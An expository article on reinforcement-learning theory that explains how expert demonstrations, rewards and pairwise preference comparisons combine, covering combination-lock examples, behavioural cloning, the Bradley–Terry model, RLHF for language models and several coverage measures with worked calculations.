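# Theory of combining expert demonstrations with preference or reward feedback

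## Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons: the learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a learner, usually a computer program, learns to act well by trying things and observing what happens. In imitation learning, it copies recordings of an expert. Many working systems use both, starting with imitation. Engineers train a robot arm on recordings of a human operator and then let it practise. AI companies train chatbots on example answers and then adjust them using human judgements of which reply is better. Theorists who study this combination try to work out how many fewer trials or judgements a learner needs if it starts by imitating an expert.

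Learning by trial and error alone can take an enormous number of trials, and on a physical machine some of them cause damage. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that even experienced people struggle to turn an informal goal into a correct numerical reward. Imitation avoids both problems. It removes the need for exploration, which means deliberately trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). However, the learner then knows only what the expert did.

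### The episodic decision process

Most of the theory concerns the episodic Markov decision process. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe it as follows. The learner acts in repeated episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step, the learner sees a state, picks one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The environment draws the new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current step, state and action. This is the Markov property, which means the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future.

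A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state at each step. Running it for one episode produces a trajectory, the list of states visited and actions taken. The value V(π) is the average total reward that π earns in an episode, and the best policy, π⋆, is the one with the highest value. In the learning problem, the learner does not know all of the environment's probabilities and rewards. If it did, it could compute π⋆ by working backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and later value.

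Papers use different conventions, which matters when comparing bounds. Foster and Rakhlin scale rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1. Other papers allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the total can reach H. With H = 20, an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum total reward on the first scale and a two-hundredth on the second. Some texts, such as the tutorial *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* by Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), discount future rewards instead of using a horizon. Foster and Rakhlin regard the core ideas as largely the same either way.

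### A lock with one combination

The combination lock is a standard example of how long exploration can take. The learner chooses one of A actions at each of H steps. One sequence of actions opens the lock and earns a reward of 1 at the end, and every other sequence earns 0. With H = 20 and A = 2, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so a learner that chooses actions at random needs about a million episodes, on average, to see its first reward. A learner that never repeats a sequence needs about half as many.

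How hard the lock is depends on what the learner observes along the way. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, a wrong action sends the learner to a recognisable dead-end state. Random pressing still takes on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. But a learner that tracks where it entered the dead end can identify the wrong action at one step from each failure, so with two actions it fails at most twenty times. More generally, Foster and Rakhlin show that optimistic algorithms, which treat untried options as promising, have losses that grow only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

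*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) constructs a lock with no visible dead end, which displays the same blank observation until the final step. It proves that any learner needs on the order of A^(m−1) episodes to solve such a lock of length m (the final step needs no choice). This blind lock is the more relevant version here because text generation closely resembles it.

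On the blind lock, a single demonstration replaces the whole search, because the learner can copy the twenty recorded actions and succeed at the first attempt. The demonstration takes almost no effort to produce if the expert set the combination. But if the expert found the combination by search, the expert had to run those million episodes, and a bound that counts only the learner's own episodes omits them.

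### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists count a learner's cost in two main ways. Regret adds up the shortfall over all T episodes of learning, where π_t is the policy that the learner uses in episode t:

Regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [V(π⋆) − V(π_t)]

Sample complexity is the number of episodes the learner needs to return, with high probability, a policy within a chosen error ε of the best. It ignores how badly the learner performs during those episodes, so it suits learning in a simulator. Regret counts that performance, which makes it more suitable in a hospital, where each episode is a patient's treatment.

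On the blind lock, searching from a list incurs an average regret of about 524,000, one unit for each failure, and none after it finds the correct sequence. Copying a correct demonstration has zero regret. If the expert's sequence instead earns a reward of only 0.5, while some unknown sequence earns 1, a learner that imitates and never explores incurs a regret of 0.5 in every episode, which adds up to 500 after a thousand episodes and 500,000 after a million. Its total regret is still lower than that of list search until about the millionth episode. Imitating a mediocre expert can therefore be the right decision for a very long time, and any more sophisticated method has to outperform imitation as well as learning without demonstrations.

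A regret bound can be converted into a sample-complexity bound by what Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the online-to-batch technique in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The learner picks one of its T past policies at random, and the expected shortfall of that policy is the regret divided by T. If regret is at most 10√T, the shortfall is at most 10/√T, which reaches 0.1 at T = 10,000. Halving the error ε takes four times as many episodes, which is why these bounds contain the factor 1/ε². Good sample complexity does not imply low regret, because a learner can run poor policies throughout training and still output an excellent one at the end.

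### Demonstrations and behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a trajectory from an expert with no reward attached. Papers make different assumptions about the expert. Foster and colleagues allow any policy and ask only how close the learner comes to it. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes an expert whose value is within a small margin of the best. Macuglia and colleagues assume the demonstrator is the best policy, the same one that the later comparisons favour. If the expert is perfect, enough demonstrations would eventually teach the learner the best policy, and feedback only reduces how many it needs. Demonstrations alone cannot do this if the expert is imperfect, however many there are.

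The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which turns imitation into ordinary supervised prediction. The learner treats each recorded state as a question and the expert's action as the right answer, then looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise over π: Σ (over demonstrations) Σ (over steps) log π(expert's action | state)

In a small problem this comes down to counting. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses a slightly smoothed count, in which N(s, a) is the number of times the expert took action a in state s at a given step, and N(s) is the number of times the expert was in s at all:

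π(a | s) = (N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + A)

The added 1 keeps every action possible, but it lowers the success rate on the lock. After one demonstration, the smoothed policy picks the right action with probability 2/3 at each step, so it opens the lock about once in 3,300 episodes. That is far better than random guessing, which succeeds about once in a million, but far worse than plain copying, which always works. After a hundred demonstrations, the smoothed policy opens the lock in 82% of episodes.

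The reason to accept that cost has to do with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree, it is not symmetric, and it is infinite if p ever does something to which q gives zero probability. For whole trajectories, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* adds up the divergence at each step, averaged over the states that p visits. On the lock, with natural logarithms, the divergence from the expert to the one-demonstration clone is 20 × log(1.5) ≈ 8.1, and e^(−8.1) is the same one-in-3,300 chance as before. Many algorithms then penalise the learner for moving away from the cloned policy, measuring the distance as KL(learner ‖ clone). If the clone had ruled out every action that the expert never took, trying any of those actions would carry an infinite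 penalty.

Demonstrations record how a competent policy behaves in the states it visits. They contain no information about which policies would perform better or what to do in states the expert never entered. A policy trained to imitate the expert may reach such a state after a single mistake.

### Rewards and pairwise comparisons

A numerical reward scores the learner's behavior on a scale shared across episodes, so the learner can tell which attempts were better. But a reward covers only what the learner tried, and when it comes at the end of an episode, it does not identify the step that went wrong.

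Preference feedback is a judgement of which of two trajectories, or two written responses, is better. Its appeal is practical. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that both people and AI systems find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. To do mathematics with such judgements, theorists need a model of the judge, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each trajectory τ has a hidden reward R(τ), and that

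P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) interprets this as describing a noisy labeller who usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, mostly when the two are close. The learner fits the hidden rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable.

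The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal whether anything is good in absolute terms. Lambert makes the same point about real data, where the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all the answers are wrong. A learner given comparisons still has to explore. On the blind lock, two random sequences both fail in all but about one in 524,000 pairs, and when both fail the judge chooses at random. Even when one of the two does open the lock, a reward gap of 1 means the judge picks it only 73% of the time.

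A less obvious weakness comes from the shape of σ, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

| Reward gap | Chance the better one wins | Slope of σ | 1 / slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Chen and colleagues explain that the learner estimates a probability from wins and losses, so recovering the reward gap in effect means dividing the error in that probability by the slope. An error of one percentage point in the probability becomes an error of 0.04 in the reward gap when the two options are evenly matched, and about 1.5 when their rewards differ by five.

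A learner gets almost no information from comparisons in which the judge always prefers the same answer. Suppose two answers score five and six points above a weak third answer. In a thousand comparisons with the weak answer, the first loses about seven times and the second about two or three times, which is too small a difference to rank them reliably. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons are enough.

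In regret bounds this difficulty appears as a constant, which Macuglia and colleagues write as κ, equal to the largest value of 1/slope over all the features and weights the model permits. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so κ is finite as long as the features and weights are bounded, but it grows roughly like e raised to the largest possible score. A bound that contains κ may therefore be finite but too large to be useful when some answers are clearly better than others, as in any task with one correct solution.

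Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential reflects a fault in earlier algorithms, some of which kept comparing new answers with answers from the weak starting model. They tested this on a language model with eight billion parameters. The distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds of training when one response in each pair always came from the starting model, but it kept changing when both came from the current model. Win rates against the starting model differed little (89% and 91%), as one would expect at the flat end of σ.

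Their remedy is to periodically replace the opponent with the best policy so far, which keeps the comparisons close. It yields the first sample-complexity bound for this problem that is polynomial in the reward range R_max, assuming preference probabilities are linear in known features. However, the bound grows as R_max⁷, which is larger than e^(R_max) alone until R_max passes about 21, so the improvement on paper is limited to very lopsided problems. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that takes the same approach, measuring regret in lost comparisons instead of lost reward.

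### Language models

The best-known use of demonstrations with feedback is training chatbots. Lambert traces the recipe from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to the present. Engineers start with a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on demonstrations. This step is called supervised fine-tuning and is the language-model form of behavioural cloning. InstructGPT used about 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people. Next, engineers collect comparisons between the model's responses, on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and fit a reward model, a network that predicts the Bradley–Terry reward. Finally, they run reinforcement learning against the predicted reward, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its fine-tuned starting point. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million demonstrations and a million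 comparisons, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program marks the answer right or wrong. DeepSeek's R1 made checkable rewards central to training, and several 2026 recipes train separate specialists, then merge them into one model.

This training fits the decision process exactly, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) spells out how. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the new state. Every reward is zero until the model produces its end-of-sequence token, when the whole response receives its grade. The transitions are deterministic and known in advance, unlike those of a robot, whose movements have uncertain results. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that methods designed for deterministic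 processes therefore apply.

*CPGD* (2025) describes both a token-level process and a response-level one, in which the entire response is a single action and the episode lasts one step. Lambert prefers the response-level description and says that the usual setup has no state transitions. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities and the reward arrives only at the end, the two descriptions differ only in how they count steps and actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the token-level process has a horizon of 100 and 50,000 actions per step, while the response-level process has a horizon of 1 and about 10⁴⁷⁰ actions.

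Known transitions help only so much, because the learner still doesn't know the reward. As in the blind lock, a model halfway through a wrong proof gets no signal that it has made a mistake, and it has more actions to choose from at each step. Guarantees that are polynomial in the number of states don't help when every distinct piece of text is a state. The problem is feasible because the starting policy already gives reasonable probability to many good responses, a property that theorists call coverage. The transitions are no longer known when the model calls external tools or holds a conversation, because search results and user replies become part of the state and the model cannot predict them.

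Demonstrations take resources to produce here too. Lambert reports that stronger models have replaced people as the writers of demonstrations for most tasks, while leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage (a small contract for them costs about half a million dollars). The training of R1 began with more than 100,000 heavily filtered worked solutions from R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. R1 needed less search because that search had already taken place during R1-Zero's training.

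## Measures of how well data covers good behaviour

Demonstrations and starting policies reduce the need for exploration only to the extent that they already cover what a good policy does. Theorists measure this coverage in several easily confused ways. Each compares frequencies under a good policy with frequencies in the data, but these may be frequencies of states, of actions in a state or of entire responses. The same data can therefore score almost perfectly on one measure and infinitely badly on another.

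### A lock with two steps

A small version of the lock with a visible dead end has two steps and two buttons. At step 1, the correct button leads to a live state and the other leads to the dead end. At step 2, the correct button earns a reward of 1 in the live state, and neither button earns a reward in the dead end. The data come from a policy that presses the correct button 80% of the time at step 1 but only 10% of the time at step 2, whichever state it is in. It therefore opens the lock in 8% of episodes.

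Most of the measures use a policy's occupancy, written d_h^π(s, a), which is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. At step 2 the occupancies are:

| State and button | Best policy | Data policy | Highest possible for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, right | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Live, wrong | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Dead end, right | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Dead end, wrong | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |

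### Concentrability

The most demanding measure is all-policy concentrability. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a data distribution μ and a set of policies Π:

C_conc(μ) = max over π in Π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)

On the lock this is 1/0.02 = 50. The worst ratio comes from pressing the right button in the dead end, which no sensible policy would aim to do. This ratio still matters because many offline algorithms, which learn from logged data without acting, estimate the value of every action and then choose the highest estimate. A hundred episodes contain about two presses of that button in the dead end, so if rewards were noisy, two readings that happened to be high could make the dead end look like the best place to go. Covering every policy prevents this mistake by keeping all the estimates accurate.

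Single-policy concentrability, written C*, covers only the best policy. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Finetuning*, define it as

C* = max over h, s, a of d_h^{π⋆}(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a), counting 0/0 as 0,

where μ is now the policy that collected the data. On the lock, C* is 1/0.08 = 12.5. This weaker condition is enough for a pessimistic algorithm, which subtracts a penalty from each estimate that grows as the number of observations shrinks. Two lucky readings in the dead end then no longer look attractive, and the algorithm needs accurate estimates only where the best policy goes. Xie and colleagues prove that about H³SC*/ε² episodes suffice, where S is the number of states, and that no offline algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. (They also prove that a learner free to explore still needs about H³S·min(C*, A)/ε².)

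With three states and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 30,000 episodes for the lock, ignoring constants. The data policy opens the lock once every 12.5 episodes on average, and one success is enough to learn the combination. The bound has to hold for the hardest problem of that size, including ones with random transitions, so it is useful for showing how the number of episodes needed scales with C*.

Perfect demonstrations have C* = 1, but their all-policy concentrability is infinite because the expert never takes a wrong action. The demonstrations also don't include rewards, which the pessimistic algorithm needs, so a low C* alone is not enough for a learner to improve on an expert.

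### The right states with the wrong actions

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a condition that ignores actions:

max over h, s of d_h^{π⋆}(s) / d_h^μ(s) ≤ C

They state it for features of the state, which must contain everything that matters for choosing actions. On the lock, C is 1.25 because the data policy reaches the live state 80% of the time. If the data policy never pressed the right button at step 2, C would still be 1.25, but C* would be infinite and the logs would contain no record of what that button does.

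A learner that can still act can fill this gap by running the data policy for step 1 and then pressing a button at random. This raises the occupancy of the pair (live, right) to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and lowers the ratio from 12.5 to 2.5. In general, trying all A actions equally often turns a state ratio of C into a state-action ratio of at most A × C at that step. Uchendu and colleagues prove that a method built on this idea comes within about C·H^{5/2}·S^{1/2}·A/√T of the best value after T episodes, but this guarantee does not cover a learner that has only the logs.

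### Coverability

The measures so far grade particular data. Coverability describes the environment instead, and its value is the same whatever data the learner has. It is the lowest all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed by somebody who knew the environment completely:

C_cov = min over μ of C_conc(μ)

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* proves that this equals a simpler quantity. At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy could reach it. The quantity is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest. On the lock, the last column of the table adds up to 4, and the distribution that achieves this value visits all four pairs equally often.

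The two longer locks from the previous section differ in coverability. When the dead end is visible, each step has at most two states and two buttons, so C_cov stays at 4 however long the lock is. On the blind lock, the learner's state is the record of its own presses. A twenty-step blind lock has 2²⁰ possible records, each of which some policy can produce with certainty, so C_cov is 1,048,576.

Xie and colleagues show that low coverability is enough for efficient exploration even if the learner has no data and does not know which distribution achieves the minimum. With high probability, regret is at most of the order of

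H · √(C_cov · T · log|F|),

up to further logarithmic factors, where F is the learner's set of candidate value functions. The algorithm, GOLF, keeps every candidate that fits its observations and follows the most optimistic one. In the proof, they write off the learner's errors at each state-action pair until it has visited the pair often enough. The total written off is at most 2C_cov per step. After that, the accumulated observations keep the errors small.

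The number of states does not appear in the bound. In a video game with millions of possible screens but a few underlying situations, coverability is at most the number of situations times the number of actions. The theorem assumes completeness, which means that if the learner takes any candidate in F and works out what it implies one step earlier, the result is also in F. Xie and colleagues leave open whether the theorem holds without this assumption.

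A single-policy version of coverability would equal 1 in every environment, because one can always choose μ to be the best policy's visit distribution. It therefore would not indicate how hard exploration is, and no similar result holds for it.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) extends the idea to preference feedback by comparing whole trajectories. Its algorithm needs about C_cov·log|Π|/ε² episodes, apart from a factor exponential in the reward range. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that this bound depends on the best possible coverage, not on the coverage of a fixed reference policy, which may be poor. For text, however, coverability over all possible policies equals the number of possible responses, so the bound is useful only if Π is much smaller than the set of all policies.

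### Ratios between whole sequences

For language models, theorists usually compare the probabilities of complete responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use two versions for a prompt x, a good policy π⋆ and a reference policy π_ref:

Worst case: C_∞(x) = max over y of π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Average: C(x) = average of π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y drawn from π⋆

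On the lock, the best policy always produces the same sequence and the data policy produces it 8% of the time, so the worst-case and average ratios are both 12.5. They can differ widely when the best policy occasionally gives a response that the reference policy almost never gives. Suppose π⋆ gives answer A with probability 0.999 and answer B with probability 0.001, while π_ref gives them with probabilities 0.5 and one in a million. The ratio for B is 1,000, but the average is about 3. Huang and colleagues note that the worst case can be exponentially larger than the average for softmax policies, which include language models.

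Sequence ratios become large because the ratios for individual tokens multiply, just as token probabilities do:

π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = Π_h [π⋆(y_h | x, y_1…y_{h−1}) / π_ref(y_h | x, y_1…y_{h−1})]

If the reference policy gives the right token a probability of 0.8 at each step, each factor is 1.25. The product is 87 after 20 steps and 4.9 billion after 100.

State-action ratios need not grow like this. Suppose there are 100 one-button locks in a row, a mistake on one has no effect on the next, and the data policy gets each right 80% of the time. C* is then 1.25. Almost no recording has every press right, but together the recordings show the right button for each lock, and an offline learner can combine them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that the state-action ratio is always the smaller of the two and that the gap can be exponential. More surprisingly, it shows that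 the state-action ratio is enough even when the data contain only one overall score per trajectory, a setting that *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also studies.

This helps little with text, because the state is everything written so far. The occupancy at the last token is therefore the probability of the whole response, and C* equals the worst-case sequence ratio. It may help that most tokens are easy to predict. If 95 of the 100 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other five have 0.8, the ratio is about 3.4.

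### The coverage profile and best-of-N

A single bad response can make the worst-case ratio enormous even if it hardly matters. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, avoid this by choosing a scale N and measuring how much of the target policy's behaviour lies beyond it:

Cov_N(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) = probability, over prompts and responses drawn from π⋆, that π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≥ N

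Lower values of the profile are better. On the lock, the profile is 1 for every N up to 12.5 and 0 for larger N. In the example with answers A and B, it is 0.001 at N = 100.

The scale corresponds to a number of attempts. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. It can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given response in N attempts is at most N times its probability under the model. Best-of-N therefore never raises the probability of any response more than N-fold, a fact used in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). If the target policy gives a response far more than N times the model's probability, best-of-N cannot match the target's probability for that response.

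Chen and colleagues prove both directions, assuming that the reward is exact. If Cov_M is at most one half, then N ≥ 2M·log(1/ε) attempts bring the average reward within Cov_M + ε of the target policy's. On the lock with M = 13 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 120 attempts. A 99% chance of success actually takes 56, so the bound is about twice what is needed.

Conversely, for any N there is some reward function on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof gives a reward of 1 to exactly those responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the target policy. On the lock, the bound for six attempts is 0.5, and the actual shortfall is 0.61. The bound need not hold for other reward functions. A maths problem, for example, may have many correct solutions, and a model that rarely writes the target policy's solution may often write a different one that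 is just as good.

When the reward model is inexact, more attempts also give more chances to pick a response whose reward it overestimates. The bounds of Huang and colleagues therefore contain a second term, √N times the reward model's typical error, which grows with the number of attempts N. The chance of missing a good response falls exponentially in N/C_∞ if the worst-case ratio C_∞ is small, but if only the average ratio C is small, the corresponding term in their bound falls more slowly, like C/N.

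### Why the average is not enough

KL divergence and the coverage profile both summarise the distribution of log(π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for a response y drawn from π⋆. KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) is the mean, and Cov_N is the tail probability that the log-ratio is at least log N.

Two models can have the same mean and very different tails. Suppose every prompt has one correct answer, which π⋆ always gives. A hedging model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% on every prompt. A patchy model gives it a probability of 100% on 90% of prompts and one in ten billion on the rest.

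| | Hedging model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from π⋆ | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Coverage profile at N = 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Success with 1 attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Success with 20 attempts | 88% | 90% |
| Success with 100 attempts | 99.997% | 90% |

The patchy model is much better to use as it is, and the hedging model is the better one to search with.

KL does limit the tail to some extent. Chen and colleagues prove that

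Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

and that for some pairs of models this is nearly exact. The patchy model is close to such a case: at N = 10 billion the bound is 0.105 and the true value 0.1. Because N enters only through its logarithm, the guarantee is very weak. The lock's KL is log 12.5 ≈ 2.53, and from that number alone one could promise a profile below 1% only at about N = 10¹¹⁰. An average ratio of 12.5 promises the same at N = 1,250, since Cov_N can never exceed C/N.

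KL can fall even as coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. The demonstrator chose among the valid paths by one rule in 90% of the fine-tuning graphs and by the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model could not tell the two groups apart. KL fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then deteriorated. This happens because the model shifts probability towards the more common rule. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two rules has a KL of 0.69 and a profile of 0 at N = 4. If it moves to a 90–10 split, KL drops to 0.33, but the profile rises to 0.1 because, in the 10% of graphs that follow the rarer rule, the demonstrator's path is now ten times less likely than it should be.

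A second experiment varied the length of the path. The final KL grew in proportion to length, while the profile stayed the same. A small share of the graphs was too hard for the model to learn, and each failure added more to the KL when the path was longer. But a missed response counts only once in the profile, however badly the model misses it.

### How the measures rank

The table compares three data policies on the two-step lock. The third presses the right button 80% of the time at step 1 and never at step 2.

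| Measure | Partly competent | Expert | Never right at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-policy concentrability | 50 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Single-policy concentrability C* | 12.5 | 1 | ∞ |
| State-only ratio | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Coverability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sequence-level ratio | 12.5 | 1 | ∞ |
| Coverage profile at N = 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

C* is at most all-policy concentrability, and the state-only ratio is at most C*. Coverability is also at most all-policy concentrability, by definition. Neither coverability nor C* bounds the other. For example, an expert's data have C* = 1 even on the blind lock, where coverability is over a million. Among the sequence measures, a bound on the worst-case ratio limits the average ratio, and a bound on the average ratio limits KL, which is at most log C.

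Some papers soften these conditions by replacing a maximum with an average. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, do this for coverability and obtain a better regret bound. (One inequality in their preliminaries puts the averaged version above the maximum, which must be a misprint, since an average cannot exceed a maximum.)

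### A dataset and a policy one can sample

All these ratios describe the policy that produced the data, but a finite dataset may cover good behaviour less well than that policy does. The partly competent policy succeeds in 8% of episodes, so twenty episodes contain no success with probability 0.92²⁰, or 19%. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that if none of a language model's stored responses is good, a policy restricted to those responses fails no matter how many attempts it gets. Someone who can still run the data policy can draw more episodes.

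Theorists also make different assumptions about what a learner can do with a policy. In *Policy Finetuning*, the learner can run the reference policy and look up its action probabilities. Huang and colleagues let the learner draw responses from a language model and see each one's probability and estimated reward. Human demonstrators provide neither probabilities nor estimated rewards. Because nobody knows how likely a person was to write a given answer, one cannot in general calculate the KL divergence or the coverage profile from demonstrations, as Chen and colleagues point out. An exception is when the demonstrator is another model whose probabilities are available.

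A learner that starts from human demonstrations searches by sampling from the cloned policy, so the clone's coverage determines how many attempts the learner needs. If the demonstrators are imperfect, the clone can miss a larger share of the correct answers than of the demonstrators' responses overall. Suppose one demonstration in ten is correct, and the clone fails to cover 1% of the demonstrators' responses at scale N/10. That 1% could consist entirely of correct answers. Since correct answers make up only a tenth of the data, the clone may fail to cover as much as 10% of them at scale N.

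## What imitation guarantees about coverage

A cloned policy can get almost the same reward as the demonstrator and still never take an action that a better policy needs. This doesn't matter if training ends with imitation, but a learner that then searches by sampling from the clone will never find the missing action. Theorists therefore prove separate guarantees for a clone's value and its coverage.

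### How close the clone comes in value

The standard value guarantee is due to Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), and Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, take it as their starting point. It concerns a problem with S states and rewards of up to 1 per step. The learner clones n demonstrations by counting. In each state it takes each action as often as the demonstrator did, and in states that no demonstration reached it acts at random. On average over the sets of demonstrations it might receive,

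V(π_E) − V(clone) ≲ H²S log n / n,

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and ≲ hides a constant factor.

Most of this bound follows from a short calculation. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The clone can go wrong only in a state that none of the demonstrations reached. If the demonstrator reaches some state with probability p, all n demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that they miss it and a new episode reaches it is therefore p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than 1/n. Summing over S states and H steps gives an error probability of at most HS/n. An episode that goes wrong loses at most H, so the expected loss is at most H²S/n. The extra log n comes from allowing demonstrators who act at random. With H = 20, S = 2 and 10,000 demonstrations, the full bound is 0.74 out of a possible 20, ignoring the constant.

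Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that any method that learns from demonstrations alone falls short of the expert by at least order min{H, H²S/n} in some environment. In the worst case, a learner that only imitates therefore has little to gain from a more sophisticated method than counting how often the expert takes each action in each state.

The factor H², where H is the length of a response, looks discouraging for language models. Foster, Block and Misra worked out where it comes from. They consider a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the deterministic expert, and a total reward of at most R per episode. With high probability, the policy that assigns the highest probability to the n demonstrations falls short of the expert by at most order R log|Π| / n. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H, which explains one factor of H. The other appears when the learner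 has to learn a separate rule for every step. With S states and A actions, there are A^(HS) such policies, so log|Π| = HS log A.

With two states, two actions and 20 steps, log|Π| is 27.7. If the policy uses the same rule at every step, log|Π| drops to 1.4. If the total reward is also at most 1, the bound no longer depends on the horizon. Language models are closer to this favourable case because they use the same parameters at every position and receive one reward per response.

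For stochastic experts, the bound of Foster and colleagues generally falls only as 1/√n. It has to hold for nearly every set of demonstrations, whereas Rajaraman's bound averages over sets, so lucky and unlucky ones cancel out.

### A clone that never presses the right button

Wagenmaker and colleagues measure coverage action by action. A policy π has demonstrator action coverage γ if, in every state and for every action,

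π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_E(a | s).

A learner that samples from π may then need up to 1/γ times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action. In some problems the learner cannot match the demonstrator without this coverage, though having it does not ensure that reinforcement learning will succeed quickly.

Their example has one state, one step and three buttons. The demonstrator presses the first button 96% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. One of the two rarely pressed buttons earns a reward of 1, but the learner does not know which, and the other two buttons earn nothing. The demonstrator's value is therefore 0.02. Averaged over sets of demonstrations, the recorded frequencies equal the demonstrator's probabilities, so the clone's average value is also exactly 0.02 and cloning is perfect by the usual standard.

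With 16 demonstrations, however, there is a 52% chance that neither of the rarer buttons appears. The clone then presses the first button every time, so even a million more episodes would all earn zero reward, and the learner would still have to guess which of the other buttons gives a reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, whatever the learner does with those episodes, its expected shortfall is at least half the maximum reward in one of the two possible environments. A neural network with a softmax output never gives an action exactly zero probability, but a tiny probability has the same effect within any practical number of attempts.

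### The cost of uniform noise

Making the clone press a random button a fraction α of the time gives every action some probability but lowers the clone's success rate. On the twenty-step lock with two buttons, a clone that has learned the combination opens the lock with probability (1 − α/2)²⁰, which is only 36% at α = 0.1. Keeping the success rate at 99% requires an α of about 0.001, and any action missing from the clone then has a probability of one in 2,000 at each step.

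Wagenmaker and colleagues turn this conflict into a theorem. They construct a problem in which half of the episodes require a long run of correct actions, while the rest start in states of varying rarity where the demonstrator uses two actions equally often. Some of these states are likely to appear only once in the data, so the clone sees only one of the two actions there. If the noisy policy has to match the clone's value guarantee, its coverage γ can be at most of order

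(1/A) · H²S log n / n.

Collecting more demonstrations makes this worse, because the clone's guarantee improves and permits less noise. But the theorem's constant is 64, so with two actions the limit has no effect unless the allowed shortfall is below about 1/32.

### Adding noise only where the data are thin

The same amount of noise does more damage in a state where the learner has seen a thousand demonstrations than in one where it has seen two, because in the first it already knows what to do, while in the second the clone may be wrong anyway. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore start by treating all possible demonstrator policies as equally likely, then average them, weighting each by how well it explains the data. When the states are countable, this gives the smoothed count from *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, which adds 1 to the count of every action.

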